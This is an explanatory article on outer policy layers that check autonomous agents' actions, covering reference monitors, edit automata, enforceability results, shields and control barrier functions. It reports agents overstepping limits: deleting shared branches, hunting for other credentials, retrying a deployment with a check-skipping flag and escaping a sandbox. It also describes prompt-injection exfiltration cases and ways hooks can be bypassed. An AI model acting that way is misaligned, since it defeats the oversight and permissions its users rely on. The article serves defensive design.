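# Constraining an autonomous agent's actions with an outer policy layer

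## What is an outer policy layer, and what problem does it try to solve?

An outer policy layer is a component that stands between an autonomous agent and the world and checks the agent's actions before they happen. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, such as a warehouse robot, a program that books travel, or a language model that writes and runs code. The layer applies a usage policy, a stated set of rules about what the agent may do. Computer security has relied on components of this kind since the 1970s. They matter more now that companies give language models direct access to files, command lines and networks, where a mistake changes something outside the conversation.

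### From goal to effect

The agent starts from a goal that a user or operator sets. It forms a plan, and the plan it is committed to at a given moment is its intention. The agent then derives a next step from the plan, such as a command to run or a message to send. That step is a proposed action until it takes effect. The policy layer receives the proposal, compares it with the usage policy and returns a verdict. If the action goes ahead, the agent observes the result, revises its plan and proposes another action.

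Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code in a version-control system such as Git, and branches exist both on the developer's own machine and on a server that the whole team shares. The agent lists the branches on the server, builds a pattern that matches the old ones and issues a command to delete them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps a log of its own agents' misbehaviour, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) adapts this example from that log. In other entries, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to alter a live database. Anthropic concluded that in each case the model had been overeager and had taken initiative in a way the user did not intend.

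An outer policy layer is an attempt to limit the damage an agent can do, without needing a person to approve each step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users for approval each time by default. Users accepted 93% of the requests and paid less attention the more they saw, according to *How we contain Claude across products*, an Anthropic engineering post from May 2026. The post divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage one failure could do. Better training has lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage grows with every permission the agent receives.

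The layer can reach four verdicts on the branch deletion. It can allow the command, which deletes the branches. It can edit the command, for instance by narrowing it to branches on the developer's own machine. It can block the command, preferably with a reason, so that the agent can try something else. Or it can ask the developer which branches she meant. Claude Code offers programmers much the same choice through hooks, which are scripts that run before the agent uses a tool. A hook can allow, deny, ask or defer, and it can rewrite the tool's input. If several hooks disagree, a denial overrides the other decisions, according to Anthropic's documentation. An edited command is a new action that the layer has not yet checked. For this reason, Claude Code can refuse a command that a hook changes after the main review.

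Anthropic's own layer would block the deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is destructive and irreversible, and the developer may have meant only her local branches. Deleting the branches on the server would certainly have helped to tidy up, but it lacked authorisation, meaning that neither the user nor the operator had permitted it.

The layer must decide on an action before it takes effect, because denying a branch deletion afterwards does not restore the branch. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a layer for coding agents, intercepts system calls, which are the requests that a running program makes to the operating system. It checks each call before the system executes it, so a denied operation never happens and the harmless rest of the same script can continue. *Kairos* (2026) proposes a less disruptive arrangement, in which the layer holds an effect back while the agent continues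 with provisional results, and decides only when the effect is due to become final. This works for a message that can wait, but if the agent needs an answer at once, as when it fetches a web page, the layer must judge the request before it is sent.

### Soundness and transparency

Two standards for judging a layer come from *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003), which studies program monitors that can suppress or insert actions. A layer is sound if everything that takes effect obeys the usage policy. It is transparent if behaviour that already obeys the usage policy keeps its meaning. Transparency allows small changes that don't affect meaning. For example, closing a file once instead of twice, or opening two files in the other order, may make no difference to what the program does.

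Either standard is trivial to meet alone. A layer that blocks everything is sound, but it stops the agent from writing code as well as from deleting branches on the server. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor that outputs nothing can enforce any property if only soundness is required. This holds in their framework because they assume that a program that has done nothing has broken no rule. The assumption suits prohibitions, but a usage policy that includes a duty, such as warning a branch's owner before Friday, is harder to satisfy by doing nothing. A layer that allows everything is transparent because it lets every permissible action through intact, but it also lets through every forbidden action.

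In a working layer, the two standards can be measured as error rates. The false positive rate is the share of permissible actions that the layer blocks, and the miss rate is the share of prohibited actions that it lets through. Anthropic's layer uses a model judge, a language model that decides whether a proposed action complies, in two stages. The first stage, which is quick and deliberately cautious, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones and missed 6.6% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. When a slower second stage re-examined the actions the first had flagged, the false positive rate fell to 0.4% and Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17%. Fifty-two cases give only a loose estimate of the miss rate, but as one would expect, adding the second stage improved transparency and reduced soundness.

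### How the layer differs from training and from prompts

Training changes the agent's strategy, its rule for choosing actions in each situation, so it can influence behavior that an outer check cannot. A well-trained agent might ask the developer which branches she meant before writing any command, and it might behave sensibly in a situation for which nobody wrote a rule. But training doesn't guarantee such behavior. Prompt injection is the technique of planting hostile instructions in material that an agent reads. On one benchmark, prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after a hundred attempts that adapted to its responses. Anthropic concludes that such measures shape what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it is able to do.

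A rule in the prompt takes even less effort. An operator can write "never delete anything on the shared server" in a few seconds, and the agent can plan around the rule from the start instead of being blocked by it later. But the rule works only if the model notices that it applies and keeps following it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on agents that leak private information through their tool calls, places its check after the agent has composed a call and before the call runs. A check at that point does not depend on the model recognising a conflict between instructions or honestly describing its reasoning. Rules in a conversation can also get lost. Anthropic's product documentation page *Choose a permission mode* warns that its model judge rereads boundaries such as "don't push" from the transcript at every check, so a boundary can vanish when the software condenses a long session.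 The page recommends a fixed deny rule for a hard guarantee.

The outer layer's advantage is that it can block an action regardless of why the agent proposed it. It stops the branch deletion whether the agent is overeager, wrongly believes the branches are its own, was hijacked by a web page, or has acquired a goal that nobody gave it. However, the layer cannot improve the agent's plan, and *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for authorising agents' tool calls, states that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that its policy omits.

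Anthropic ran into that limit in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers because the product could not function without it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions for the agent to upload other files to those servers using the attacker's key. The filter let the files go to the attacker's account because the destination was on its list. It applied its rule correctly, but a rule that checked only the destination was too coarse to stop the upload.

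A check can sit outside the agent and still be unreliable. Anthropic groups model judges, which are outside the agent, with training and prompts as defences that work only with some probability. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code an ordinary-looking prompt whose setup steps included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have held, such as blocking the outgoing connection whatever its purpose.

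### The reference monitor

The classic account of what a firm check requires is Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The report assumed a malicious user who could write and run any program. It proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a list of what that user may do.

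Anderson set three requirements. Every reference must pass through the mechanism, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". The first two depend on the third, since without such analysis nobody can know that the mechanism works correctly and runs every time. A commercial operating system of the day met none of these requirements. Most of its supervisor program ran with the memory checks suspended. If one treated the supervisor itself as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse, and testers had already broken into it several times.

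Agents make the same requirements harder to meet, including the requirement that the check always runs. Claude Code's hooks fire when the agent calls a tool, but a file the user mentions with an @ sign enters the prompt without a tool call, so by default no hook checks it. On most events, a hook that crashes or times out also lets the action proceed, unless the operator has set it to block instead. Anthropic's documentation warns that a misspelt file name can therefore disable a ban on deleting branches.

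An agent that can edit the file holding its permissions can tamper with the policy by giving itself permission to delete the branches, and then delete them. *Agenra* therefore lets the agent request actions but not change the policy or issue approvals, and by default it checks calls in a small core whose functions have formal proofs. Nobody can give comparable proofs for a model judge, because it has too many parameters to inspect and cannot be tested on every sentence it might receive. Systems usually compromise by letting fixed rules decide the cases they can. Claude Code applies explicit rules first, approves most reading and most edits inside the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the model judge. *AgentBouncer* consults a language model only about requests that a prepared profile does not cover.

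Several fields have adapted Anderson's idea. In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider described security automata, which monitor a program's actions and terminate it at the first one that would break the rules. Edit automata later added less drastic interventions. Around the end of that decade the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" to test a military robot's lethal actions against the laws of war before the robot carried them out. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied the approach to agents that learn by trial and error. Their shield, derived from a formal specification, either gives the agent a list of safe actions or corrects an unsafe choice. *Follow the STARs* (2025) traces shields back to both program monitoring and the supervision of control software in engineering. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic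 Systems* (2026) and similar work apply the reference monitor to language-model agents, where it checks emails and web requests.

### Three difficulties

The first difficulty is interpretation. Anderson's monitor looked each request up in a table, but no table settles whether "clean up old branches" covers the shared server. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its model judge had recognised the dangerous act, such as a deletion, but misjudged whether something the user had said amounted to consent. *Kairos* argues that authorisation often depends on intent that nobody can specify in advance. A monitor that can answer only yes or no must then lean towards refusing legitimate work or letting attacks through.

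Blocking an action also conflicts with the agent's goal, which stays the same. The agent still has old branches to clear. In Anthropic's log, one agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Another retried a deployment after a failed safety check, using a flag that skips the check. Both agents treated the barrier as a technical problem to solve so they could finish the job.

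Optimisation pressure, the strength with which search or training favours whatever scores best, makes this worse. The actions that score best may be ones the layer wrongly allows. An agent that tries enough variants of a blocked command may, without trying to deceive anyone, find one that the layer misjudges, and training that rewards finished tasks can then teach the agent to use that variant regularly. Anthropic reports that more capable models blunder less often but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Some of its own models have escaped a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, to complete the task they had been given.

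## Which usage policies can be enforced by stopping or editing actions?

Even a layer that interprets every action correctly cannot enforce some usage policies. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only shut the program down. Ligatti and colleagues then asked how much more a monitor can enforce if it can also drop actions and add its own. That depends on how long the program can wait. Editing helps much less than one might expect when an agent needs the result of each action before it chooses the next.

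### Executions, properties and safety properties

An execution, or run, is a sequence of actions. If a program reads a file and then sends two messages, its run is *read; send; send*. Schneider allows infinite runs, while Ligatti and colleagues consider only finite runs of any length. Both define a security policy, which corresponds to the usage policy here, as a test on the whole set of runs that a program could produce.

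A policy is a property if one can tell whether a run complies by examining that run alone. "Never open the payroll file" is a property, because a single run shows whether the program opened the file. Confidentiality is not a property, because checking it requires comparing runs. If a program greets a customer with either "Hello" or "Good morning", whether the greeting leaks a secret depends on what the program would have written had the secret been different. A monitor observes only the current run, so it cannot enforce this policy exactly. It can enforce a stricter rule that guarantees confidentiality, such as a ban on sending anything after reading a confidential file, but the ban also stops messages that reveal nothing.

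A safety property is a rule whose breach no later action can repair. Write P(σ) when the run σ obeys the property. Then P is a safety property if:

whenever P(σ) is false, P(σ′) is also false for every run σ′ that begins with σ.

Access rules are the standard example of policies whose violations cannot be undone, since a program cannot un-read a file. But a program that violates "release every resource you acquire" by holding a printer may correct this with its next action. This rule is a liveness property, meaning that any finite run can continue in some way that satisfies it. Many rules combine the two kinds. For example, a program that must release a printer within ten steps can still comply if it is holding the printer after eight steps, but not after eleven.

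Schneider showed that a monitor which can only terminate a program can enforce only safety properties. In his example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can always do nothing.

### Monitors that halt and monitors that edit

Schneider describes a monitor as a security automaton, a machine with a set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each action. The ban on sending after reading needs two states. The automaton starts in "no file read", where it accepts any action, and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. The monitor terminates the program if it attempts an action that has no transition from the current state, and "file read" has no transition for a send. Because the state serves as memory, the monitor's decision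 can depend on everything the program has done so far. Some safety properties would need unlimited memory, but Schneider saw no sign that practical policies do.

Ligatti and colleagues treat the monitor as a device that takes in one sequence of actions and puts out another. Only the output reaches the world. They distinguish four types:

- A truncation automaton passes each action on or halts the program. It is Schneider's monitor in a new form.
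- A suppression automaton can also drop an action and let the program carry on.
- An insertion automaton can add actions or halt the program, but it cannot drop an action and continue.
- An edit automaton can do all of these things.

### Three standards of enforcement

A monitor can enforce a property in three senses, which all require soundness but differ in how much transparency they require. Let M(σ) be the monitor's complete output when the program attempts the run σ.

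- Conservative enforcement: P(M(σ)) is true for every run σ that the program might attempt.
- Precise enforcement: P(M(σ)) is true for every σ, and if P(σ) is true, the monitor puts out each action of σ unchanged before it considers the next.
- Effective enforcement: P(M(σ)) is true for every σ, and if P(σ) is true, then M(σ) ≅ σ.

The sign ≅ means "is equivalent to". Whoever specifies the system decides which runs count as equivalent. Opening a network connection and then sending data over it might be equivalent to a single command that does both. The choice has to meet the usual logical requirements (every run is equivalent to itself, for example) and one further condition:

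if σ ≅ σ′, then P(σ) is true exactly when P(σ′) is true.

The condition prevents a designer from declaring a forbidden run to be as good as a permitted one.

Conservative enforcement requires only soundness. Precise enforcement also forbids delaying or rearranging the actions of a compliant run, while effective enforcement allows both as long as the run keeps the same meaning.

Under the effective standard, suppression is useful for actions that are risky but dispensable. For example, a system might require an authenticated login and treat an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one as equivalent to the authenticated login alone. A suppression automaton drops the unauthenticated login. If an authenticated login follows, the resulting run is equivalent to the original, and if none follows, nothing improper has taken effect. A truncation automaton can't enforce this policy, because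 halting at the unauthenticated login would also prevent the authenticated one.

Insertion suits actions that are compulsory and harmless to repeat. In Ligatti and colleagues' example, a passenger on the San Francisco cable car must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding. If a passenger boards without having shown one, the insertion automaton adds the missing action. If she shows her ticket later anyway, the output contains that action twice.

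### A payment that needs an approval

Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices as long as a manager approves each payment. The approval can come before or after the payment, so *pay; approve* ≅ *approve; pay*. The agent files each approval as a document signed by the manager, and each approval covers one payment. An approval without a payment is allowed. The example adapts a policy from Ligatti and colleagues for a small market, where customers must pay for the apples they take but can do so before or after taking them.

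Any of the four monitors can let the payment through if the agent files the approval first, but a payment attempted before the approval is harder to handle.

A truncation automaton must then pass the payment on or halt the agent. If it passes the payment on and the agent never files an approval, an unapproved payment has taken effect. If it halts the agent just before the agent would have filed the approval, it has cut off a compliant run. Adding more states to the automaton would not help, because the two runs are identical up to the point where it must decide.

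A suppression automaton can also drop the payment but cannot reinsert it later. If the approval follows, the output contains an approval and no payment, which is not equivalent to what the agent did.

An insertion automaton could add its own approval and let the payment through, but it cannot drop the genuine approval when the agent files it later. Unless the automaton halts the agent at that point, the output contains two approvals for one payment, and the extra one would cover another payment that no manager had seen. The automaton would also forge the manager's signature, which the abstract model permits.

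An edit automaton can hold the payment by suppressing *pay* and recording the amount in its state. If the agent files the approval, the automaton outputs the approval and the payment together; otherwise, the payment never happens. Both outcomes meet the standard for effective enforcement.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that a version of this method works for any property of finite runs, as long as a computer can check whether a given run obeys it. The edit automaton withholds actions until the run so far complies, then releases the withheld actions in their original order. This leaves a compliant run unchanged and cuts a non-compliant one back to its longest compliant beginning.

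The general method can block harmless actions. Suppose the agent saves a report, makes a payment, emails a client and finishes without filing an approval. The report takes effect, but the payment and the harmless email do not. A monitor built for this policy could release the email before the payment if their order doesn't matter. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, argue that the usual definition of transparency is too weak here, because it protects only runs that comply from beginning to end. They suggest that a practical suppression monitor should remove the offending actions from a run that violates the policy and keep the rest.

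When an agent runs permanently, holding actions back works for renewal properties, meaning policies for which every compliant run keeps returning to a point where everything so far complies. Suppose the agent always makes a new payment before it files the approval for the previous one, so that every payment is eventually approved but at least one is always awaiting approval. A monitor that waits until no payment is awaiting approval would never release anything. It would have to release each payment separately once its approval is filed, and the designer would have to count the rearranged run as equivalent to the original.

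### Why editing does not extend precise enforcement

The edit automaton succeeds by delaying actions, but under precise enforcement a monitor may not delay the actions of a compliant run. Ligatti and colleagues prove that if a program may emit any sequence of actions, each of the four monitors can precisely enforce exactly the safety properties, so the ability to drop or insert actions does not let a monitor precisely enforce more properties.

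Suppose a monitor precisely enforces a property that is not a safety property. Then some run σ breaks the property, and a longer run σ′ that begins with σ obeys it. In the payment example, σ is *pay* and σ′ is *pay; approve*. Since the program may emit any sequence, it may stop after σ, so the monitor must alter σ to make the output comply. But the program may instead continue to σ′, in which case precise enforcement requires the monitor to have passed on every action of σ unchanged, as it arrived. The monitor cannot both alter σ and pass it on unchanged, so no monitor can precisely enforce such a property.

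Conversely, a truncation automaton can precisely enforce any safety property by halting the program just before the first action that would violate it. Later actions cannot repair such a violation, so compliant runs never contain one and the monitor never interrupts them.

The result changes if something else restricts what the program can do. For example, a rule may require a program to close all its files before it exits. If a tool has already inserted the closing commands at every exit, a truncation automaton can safely let the program open a file, because the program is certain to close it. A payment system that made it impossible to finish a task without filing the approval would provide a similar guarantee. Without such a guarantee, or a model of the environment that lets the layer look ahead, the layer has to be designed for a language-model agent that might take almost any action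 next.

A company that cannot accept the delay can adopt a stricter rule that requires approval before payment. A payment without prior approval then breaks the rule in a way that nothing can repair, and a monitor that can only halt the agent will prevent it. Schneider notes that a monitor for a stricter policy always enforces the looser one too, but may forbid runs that the looser one allows. Here, the company could no longer approve an urgent payment afterwards.

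### When the agent waits for a result

Ligatti and colleagues say that precise enforcement is often the right standard for interactive programs, since any delay would change what the program does. A coding agent that reads a test's output before deciding what to edit is one such program. If the paying agent waits for a confirmation number before asking for the manager's approval, and the edit automaton waits for that approval before making the payment, neither can proceed.

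*A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (Ligatti and Reddy, 2010) provides a model for monitors that handle results as well as actions. Edit automata cannot represent even a program that reads an input and prints it, because their model contains actions but no results. A mandatory results automaton sits between the program and the system, and it can respond to each action or result it receives by outputting an action or a result. When a program asks for a list of files, the automaton can pass the request on, receive the list and remove the names of hidden files before the program sees it. When a program asks to shut down the computer, the automaton can first show the user a confirmation box. It shuts the computer down if the user agrees, and otherwise returns an empty result to the program.

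The layer can handle payments like the confirmation box, by asking the manager when the agent asks to pay. If she agrees, the layer makes the payment and returns the confirmation number. If she refuses, it returns a refusal. To the agent, this looks like one slow action. The layer still cannot wait to see whether the agent will obtain approval later by some other means. Ligatti and Reddy therefore rank these automata above truncation automata but below edit automata, which can postpone a decision indefinitely. They consider that ability unrealistic in most systems. Reddy (2009) showed in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* that the model can still enforce some liveness policies, so it is not limited to safety properties.

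The layer might instead return a made-up confirmation number while still holding the payment. The agent can then keep working, but it may tell the supplier that the money is on its way, and the layer cannot recall that message if the manager later refuses the payment. Some actions cannot be faked at all. As Khoury and Hallé recount, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and wait for the reply, because nobody will reply to an email that was never sent.

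Even a legitimate edit can confuse the program if the monitor makes it silently. In *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), which introduced edit automata, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker wanted monitors to signal each change so that a harmless program could recover and continue. Schneider had considered notifying a program of a refused step and letting it try another. He found that a monitor with this option can enforce no more policies than one that can only terminate the program. The option still has a practical benefit for an agent, which can read the refusal and continue its task.

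Editing also makes usage policies harder to combine. Monitors that can only halt a program can run side by side and jointly enforce all their policies. Bauer and colleagues warn that this fails for edit automata, because one monitor may insert an action that another forbids. For example, a payment layer might send the finance department a notice that a privacy layer would have stopped. The privacy layer could run last and catch the notice, but it might then make changes that the payment layer would have rejected. Sometimes no order works. Ligatti and Reddy give the example of two policies that each require the program to begin by opening a different file.

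### Actions the layer cannot see, supply or suppress

The theorems assume that the monitor sees every relevant action and has full control over it. Ligatti and colleagues list several ways this assumption can fail. A program with direct access to a device can act unseen. An agent that makes payments can do the same through a web browser if the layer watches only the payment tool and the bank also accepts transfers on its website. Similarly, Schneider points out that the ban on sending after reading holds only if the definition of "send" covers every way the program can send a message, some of which may be obscure.

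A monitor may also be unable to supply an action. Bauer and colleagues give the example of two parties exchanging signed documents. Once one party has signed, the monitor cannot complete the exchange for the other because it doesn't have the other's private key. The monitor cannot always suppress an action either, for instance when a program writes directly to an output device. In other cases, it can suppress the action, but the program needs that action to continue, as with a request for input.

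Khoury and Hallé build such limits into the theory by sorting actions according to the monitor's power over them. The monitor can both insert and suppress a controllable action, such as opening a file. It can block a suppressible action but cannot perform it unasked, and their examples include sending an email and decrypting a file. It can add an insertable action, such as an extra delay before a request, but cannot remove one. It can only watch an observable action. Every action is suppressible in Schneider's theory and controllable in the theory of edit automata. Giving the monitor more control never reduces the set of properties it can enforce, and a monitor that can only watch can enforce only properties that every possible run already satisfies.

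This classification complicates the payment example. If the layer must leave compliant runs exactly as they were, it has to be able to stop and later reissue every action the agent attempts while an approval is outstanding. It can do this with the payment if it holds the bank credentials. Under Khoury and Hallé's classification, it can't do this with an email sent in the meantime, because it could block the email but not send it later. The company must then let emails go out ahead of held payments or give up on late approvals.

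A monitor can observe the passage of time but cannot stop it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, compares two rules for a monitor that can halt a program but not add actions. One rule forbids any login for three time units after a failure. The monitor can enforce this rule by blocking the login, even though it cannot prevent the failure or stop time. The other rule requires a delivery within three time units of every request, as long as the system keeps running. This is also a safety property, because a missed deadline cannot be undone, but the monitor cannot enforce it, because a clock tick is what finally breaks the rule. Schneider had noticed the same problem with limits on waiting time. If the limit is counted in program steps instead of seconds, halting the program also stops the count, and the rule becomes enforceable.

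Basin and colleagues turn this into an exact test. A halting monitor can enforce a property if and only if three conditions hold:

- Every breach becomes irreparable at an action that the monitor can prevent.
- A computer can decide whether a finite run is the beginning of a compliant one.
- The empty run, in which the program has done nothing, complies.

A program can carry out this test for rules that a finite-state automaton can express, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the computation may become impractical for large rules. No general procedure exists for rules that need a pushdown automaton, a machine with an unlimited stack for memory.

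When a customer-service agent promises a refund by Friday, its policy layer can face the same problem as the monitor with the delivery deadline. After the agent makes the promise, a layer that can only block actions can't ensure that the refund is issued. A layer with authority to pay could issue the refund itself. A layer without that authority would have to block all such promises, including those the agent would have kept.

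## How can a layer prevent harm that no single action reveals?

A layer has to block the promise of a refund before anything goes wrong, because by Friday it is too late to help. Other harms also build up through steps that each look reasonable. *SafePred* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate a computer, gives the example of an agent that deletes log files. Nothing breaks at the time, but later audits have no record to follow. To prevent this kind of harm, a layer has to predict what an action could lead to.

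A shield is a layer that a program computes from a formal specification and a model of the environment. It blocks actions that could make a violation unavoidable, even if the violation would come much later.

### A car approaching a cliff

Alshiekh and colleagues use a car heading for a cliff to explain why a shield has to plan ahead. In a version with small numbers, the car drives along a row of cells. At each step the agent can raise the speed by one, keep it or lower it by one, and the car then moves as many cells as its new speed. The usage policy's only rule is that the car must not go over the edge.

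A car at speed *v* that brakes as hard as it can moves *v* − 1 cells, then *v* − 2, and so on down to 1. To stop in time it needs

(*v* − 1) + (*v* − 2) + … + 1 = *v*(*v* − 1)/2

free cells. If *r* free cells remain before the cliff, the car is safe only if *r* ≥ *v*(*v* − 1)/2. With six free cells and a speed of 3, the agent has these choices:

| Choice | New speed | Free cells left | Free cells needed to stop |
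|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Keep speed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Brake | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The shield must remove only acceleration. A check of just the next step would allow the car to accelerate, since it would still be on solid ground with two cells to spare. But on the step after that, the car would move three cells even if it braked.

Looking two steps ahead would catch this case but not every case. If the car has nine free cells and a speed of 3, accelerating leaves it at speed 4 with five free cells. It then brakes, moving three cells and then two, and goes over on the third braking step.

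Shutting the agent down would not help either, because a car without a driver keeps rolling. The monitors that Schneider studied could always default to doing nothing. Here the layer cannot stop the fall, so it has to intervene at the last action it can influence. With three free cells and a speed of 3, braking is the only safe action left, so the shield in effect controls the car.

### How to compute a shield

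A formula is enough for the car. For rules and environments without a simple formula, Alshiekh and colleagues give a procedure that works for any finite model and any safety property, meaning a rule whose violation no later action can undo. Their main example is an agent that controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank.

1. The designer writes the specification in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, next or eventually. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. A program translates this into an automaton that enters an error state when a run breaks the rule.
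2. The designer describes the environment in an abstraction, a finite model that covers everything the environment might do that matters to the rule. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out at all times. The abstraction omits the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn about but which cannot make the tank overflow.
3. The program combines the automaton and the abstraction into a safety game. In each round the environment picks an observation, such as the water level, and the agent's side picks an action. The agent's side loses if the run reaches the error state.
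4. The program finds the winning region, the set of positions from which the agent's side can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. It starts with all positions that do not yet break the rule and discards those from which the environment can force a loss in the next step. It repeats this with the positions that remain until nothing more drops out. In the car example, the first pass discards speed 4 with two free cells, and the third discards speed 4 with five.
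5. In each winning position, the shield permits exactly those actions that lead to another winning position.

The tank's game has 602 states. Its solution forbids the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, a rule that nobody wrote down. Once opened, the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could flow in and none flow out. From 94 litres, that would bring the tank to its limit of 100.

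Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields have minimum interference. Such a shield forbids an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. In the game, an action that leads out of the winning region gives the environment a series of moves that forces a violation within finitely many steps. The proof constructs an environment in which each of those moves has some chance of happening, so the agent cannot bring the risk back to zero.

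Minimum interference is a form of transparency, but it depends on the abstraction. Suppose the designer allows for wind that may push the moving car one extra cell per step. Braking from speed 3 can then take five cells instead of three. With six free cells, keeping the speed could leave only two, so the shield must also forbid that and permit only braking. This restriction is unnecessary on a calm day, but the shield still has minimum interference because its abstraction allows for wind.

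### Before or after the agent chooses

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from at each step. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice with another action. Both enforce the same winning region. The preemptive version needs an agent that can work with a changing list, whereas the post-posed version can protect a finished agent that has no information about the shield. Placement also affects training, since an agent whose mistakes are always corrected may never learn to avoid them.

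A post-posed shield also needs a way to pick the substitute. In the basic design of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield chooses arbitrarily among the safe actions. If the car's agent asks to accelerate, the shield might brake, even though keeping the speed would have been safe and faster. To avoid this, the agent can submit a ranking of actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked one that is safe. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) let the user decide whether the substitute is a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action that the agent estimates has the highest value.

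A list of permitted actions is practical for a language-model agent that has a few tools with a few settings, but not for one that writes its own commands, because the possible commands are endless. The layer usually has to judge each of those commands after the agent has written it. It is also harder to find a safe action to substitute for a rejected command. Refusing the command is the closest equivalent to braking, but it is a safe default only if nothing dangerous is already under way.

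### Choosing the nearest permitted control

Robots and vehicles often choose from a continuous range of speeds or forces. For these systems, engineers use a safety filter built on a control barrier function, a method that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey. The designer chooses a function *h* of the system's state *x* that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The filter then requires

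d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety margin *h* may shrink quickly while it is large, but it may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. Among the controls *u* that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the agent's proposal *k*(*x*):

minimise ½‖*u* − *k*(*x*)‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)).

Suppose a trolley is rolling towards an edge 4 metres away, and the agent sets its speed directly. Let *h* be the distance to the edge in metres and α(*h*) = 0.5*h*. The distance shrinks at the trolley's speed *u*, so the condition becomes *u* ≤ 0.5*h*, which limits the speed to 2 metres per second at 4 metres. The filter reduces a proposed speed of 3 to 2 and leaves a proposed speed of 1.5 unchanged. At 1 metre the limit is 0.5 metres per second, so the trolley slows down as it approaches the edge and never crosses it.

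A car cannot change its speed instantly, so distance alone is a poor measure of its safety margin. For systems with limited brakes or motors, Ames and colleagues suggest that the designer pick a backup manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and define *h* as the smallest distance that would ever remain if the car started the manoeuvre now. If the brakes can slow the car by at most 1 metre per second each second, a car at speed *v* needs *v*²/2 metres to stop. With *r* metres left, *h* = *r* − *v*²/2, which closely resembles the formula for cells.

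At 6 metres and 3 metres per second, *h* is 1.5. If the car accelerates at rate *a*, *h* changes at a rate of −3 − 3*a*. With α(*h*) = 2*h*, the condition is −3 − 3*a* ≥ −3, so *a* can be at most zero. The filter replaces any proposed acceleration with constant speed and allows any proposed braking, as in the version with cells. With α(*h*) = *h*, *a* can be at most −0.5, so the car has to start braking at once. A smaller α therefore makes the filter intervene earlier and rule out some controls after which the car could still have stopped.

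If the condition holds everywhere and the controls vary smoothly enough, a system that starts safe stays safe. Ames and colleagues add that if noise or a modelling error pushes the system out of the safe set, the filter steers it back. This helps when a car drifts over a lane marking, but it can't undo irreversible harm, such as driving off a cliff. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to systems whose motion deviates from the model.

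The nearest permitted control may also be useless for the agent's goal. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes how the filter can create resting points that the designer never intended. For example, suppose a robot always proposes to move straight towards a goal behind a long wall. The filter removes the part of the motion that points into the wall, so the robot slides along it until it is directly opposite the goal. There the nearest permitted speed is zero, so the robot stays safely in place and never goes around the wall.

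### Obligations, changing rules and tolerated risk

Later shields can enforce obligations as well as prohibitions. *Follow the STARs* describes one for agents that choose each action with some probability. The shield removes actions that would make an obligation impossible to meet and gradually raises the probability of actions that the obligation requires. Suppose a factory robot must keep returning to its charger but turns towards it only 5% of the time at one junction. Each time the robot goes elsewhere, the shield might add 0.1 to the weight of the turn towards the charger. After five such visits, that turn has a weight of 0.55 against a combined 0.95 for all other choices, so the robot has about a 37% chance of taking it on the next visit. An operator can increase the added weight when the battery runs low.

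The earlier definition of minimum interference does not fit such obligations, because the robot can always visit the charger later, so no finite run breaks the rule. *Follow the STARs* instead proves that, for runs of any chosen length, a sufficiently gentle shield barely lowers the probability of any run that could still lead to compliance. With such a gentle shield, the robot may take a long time to reach the charger. The method requires knowing which states can follow which, but not how likely each transition is.

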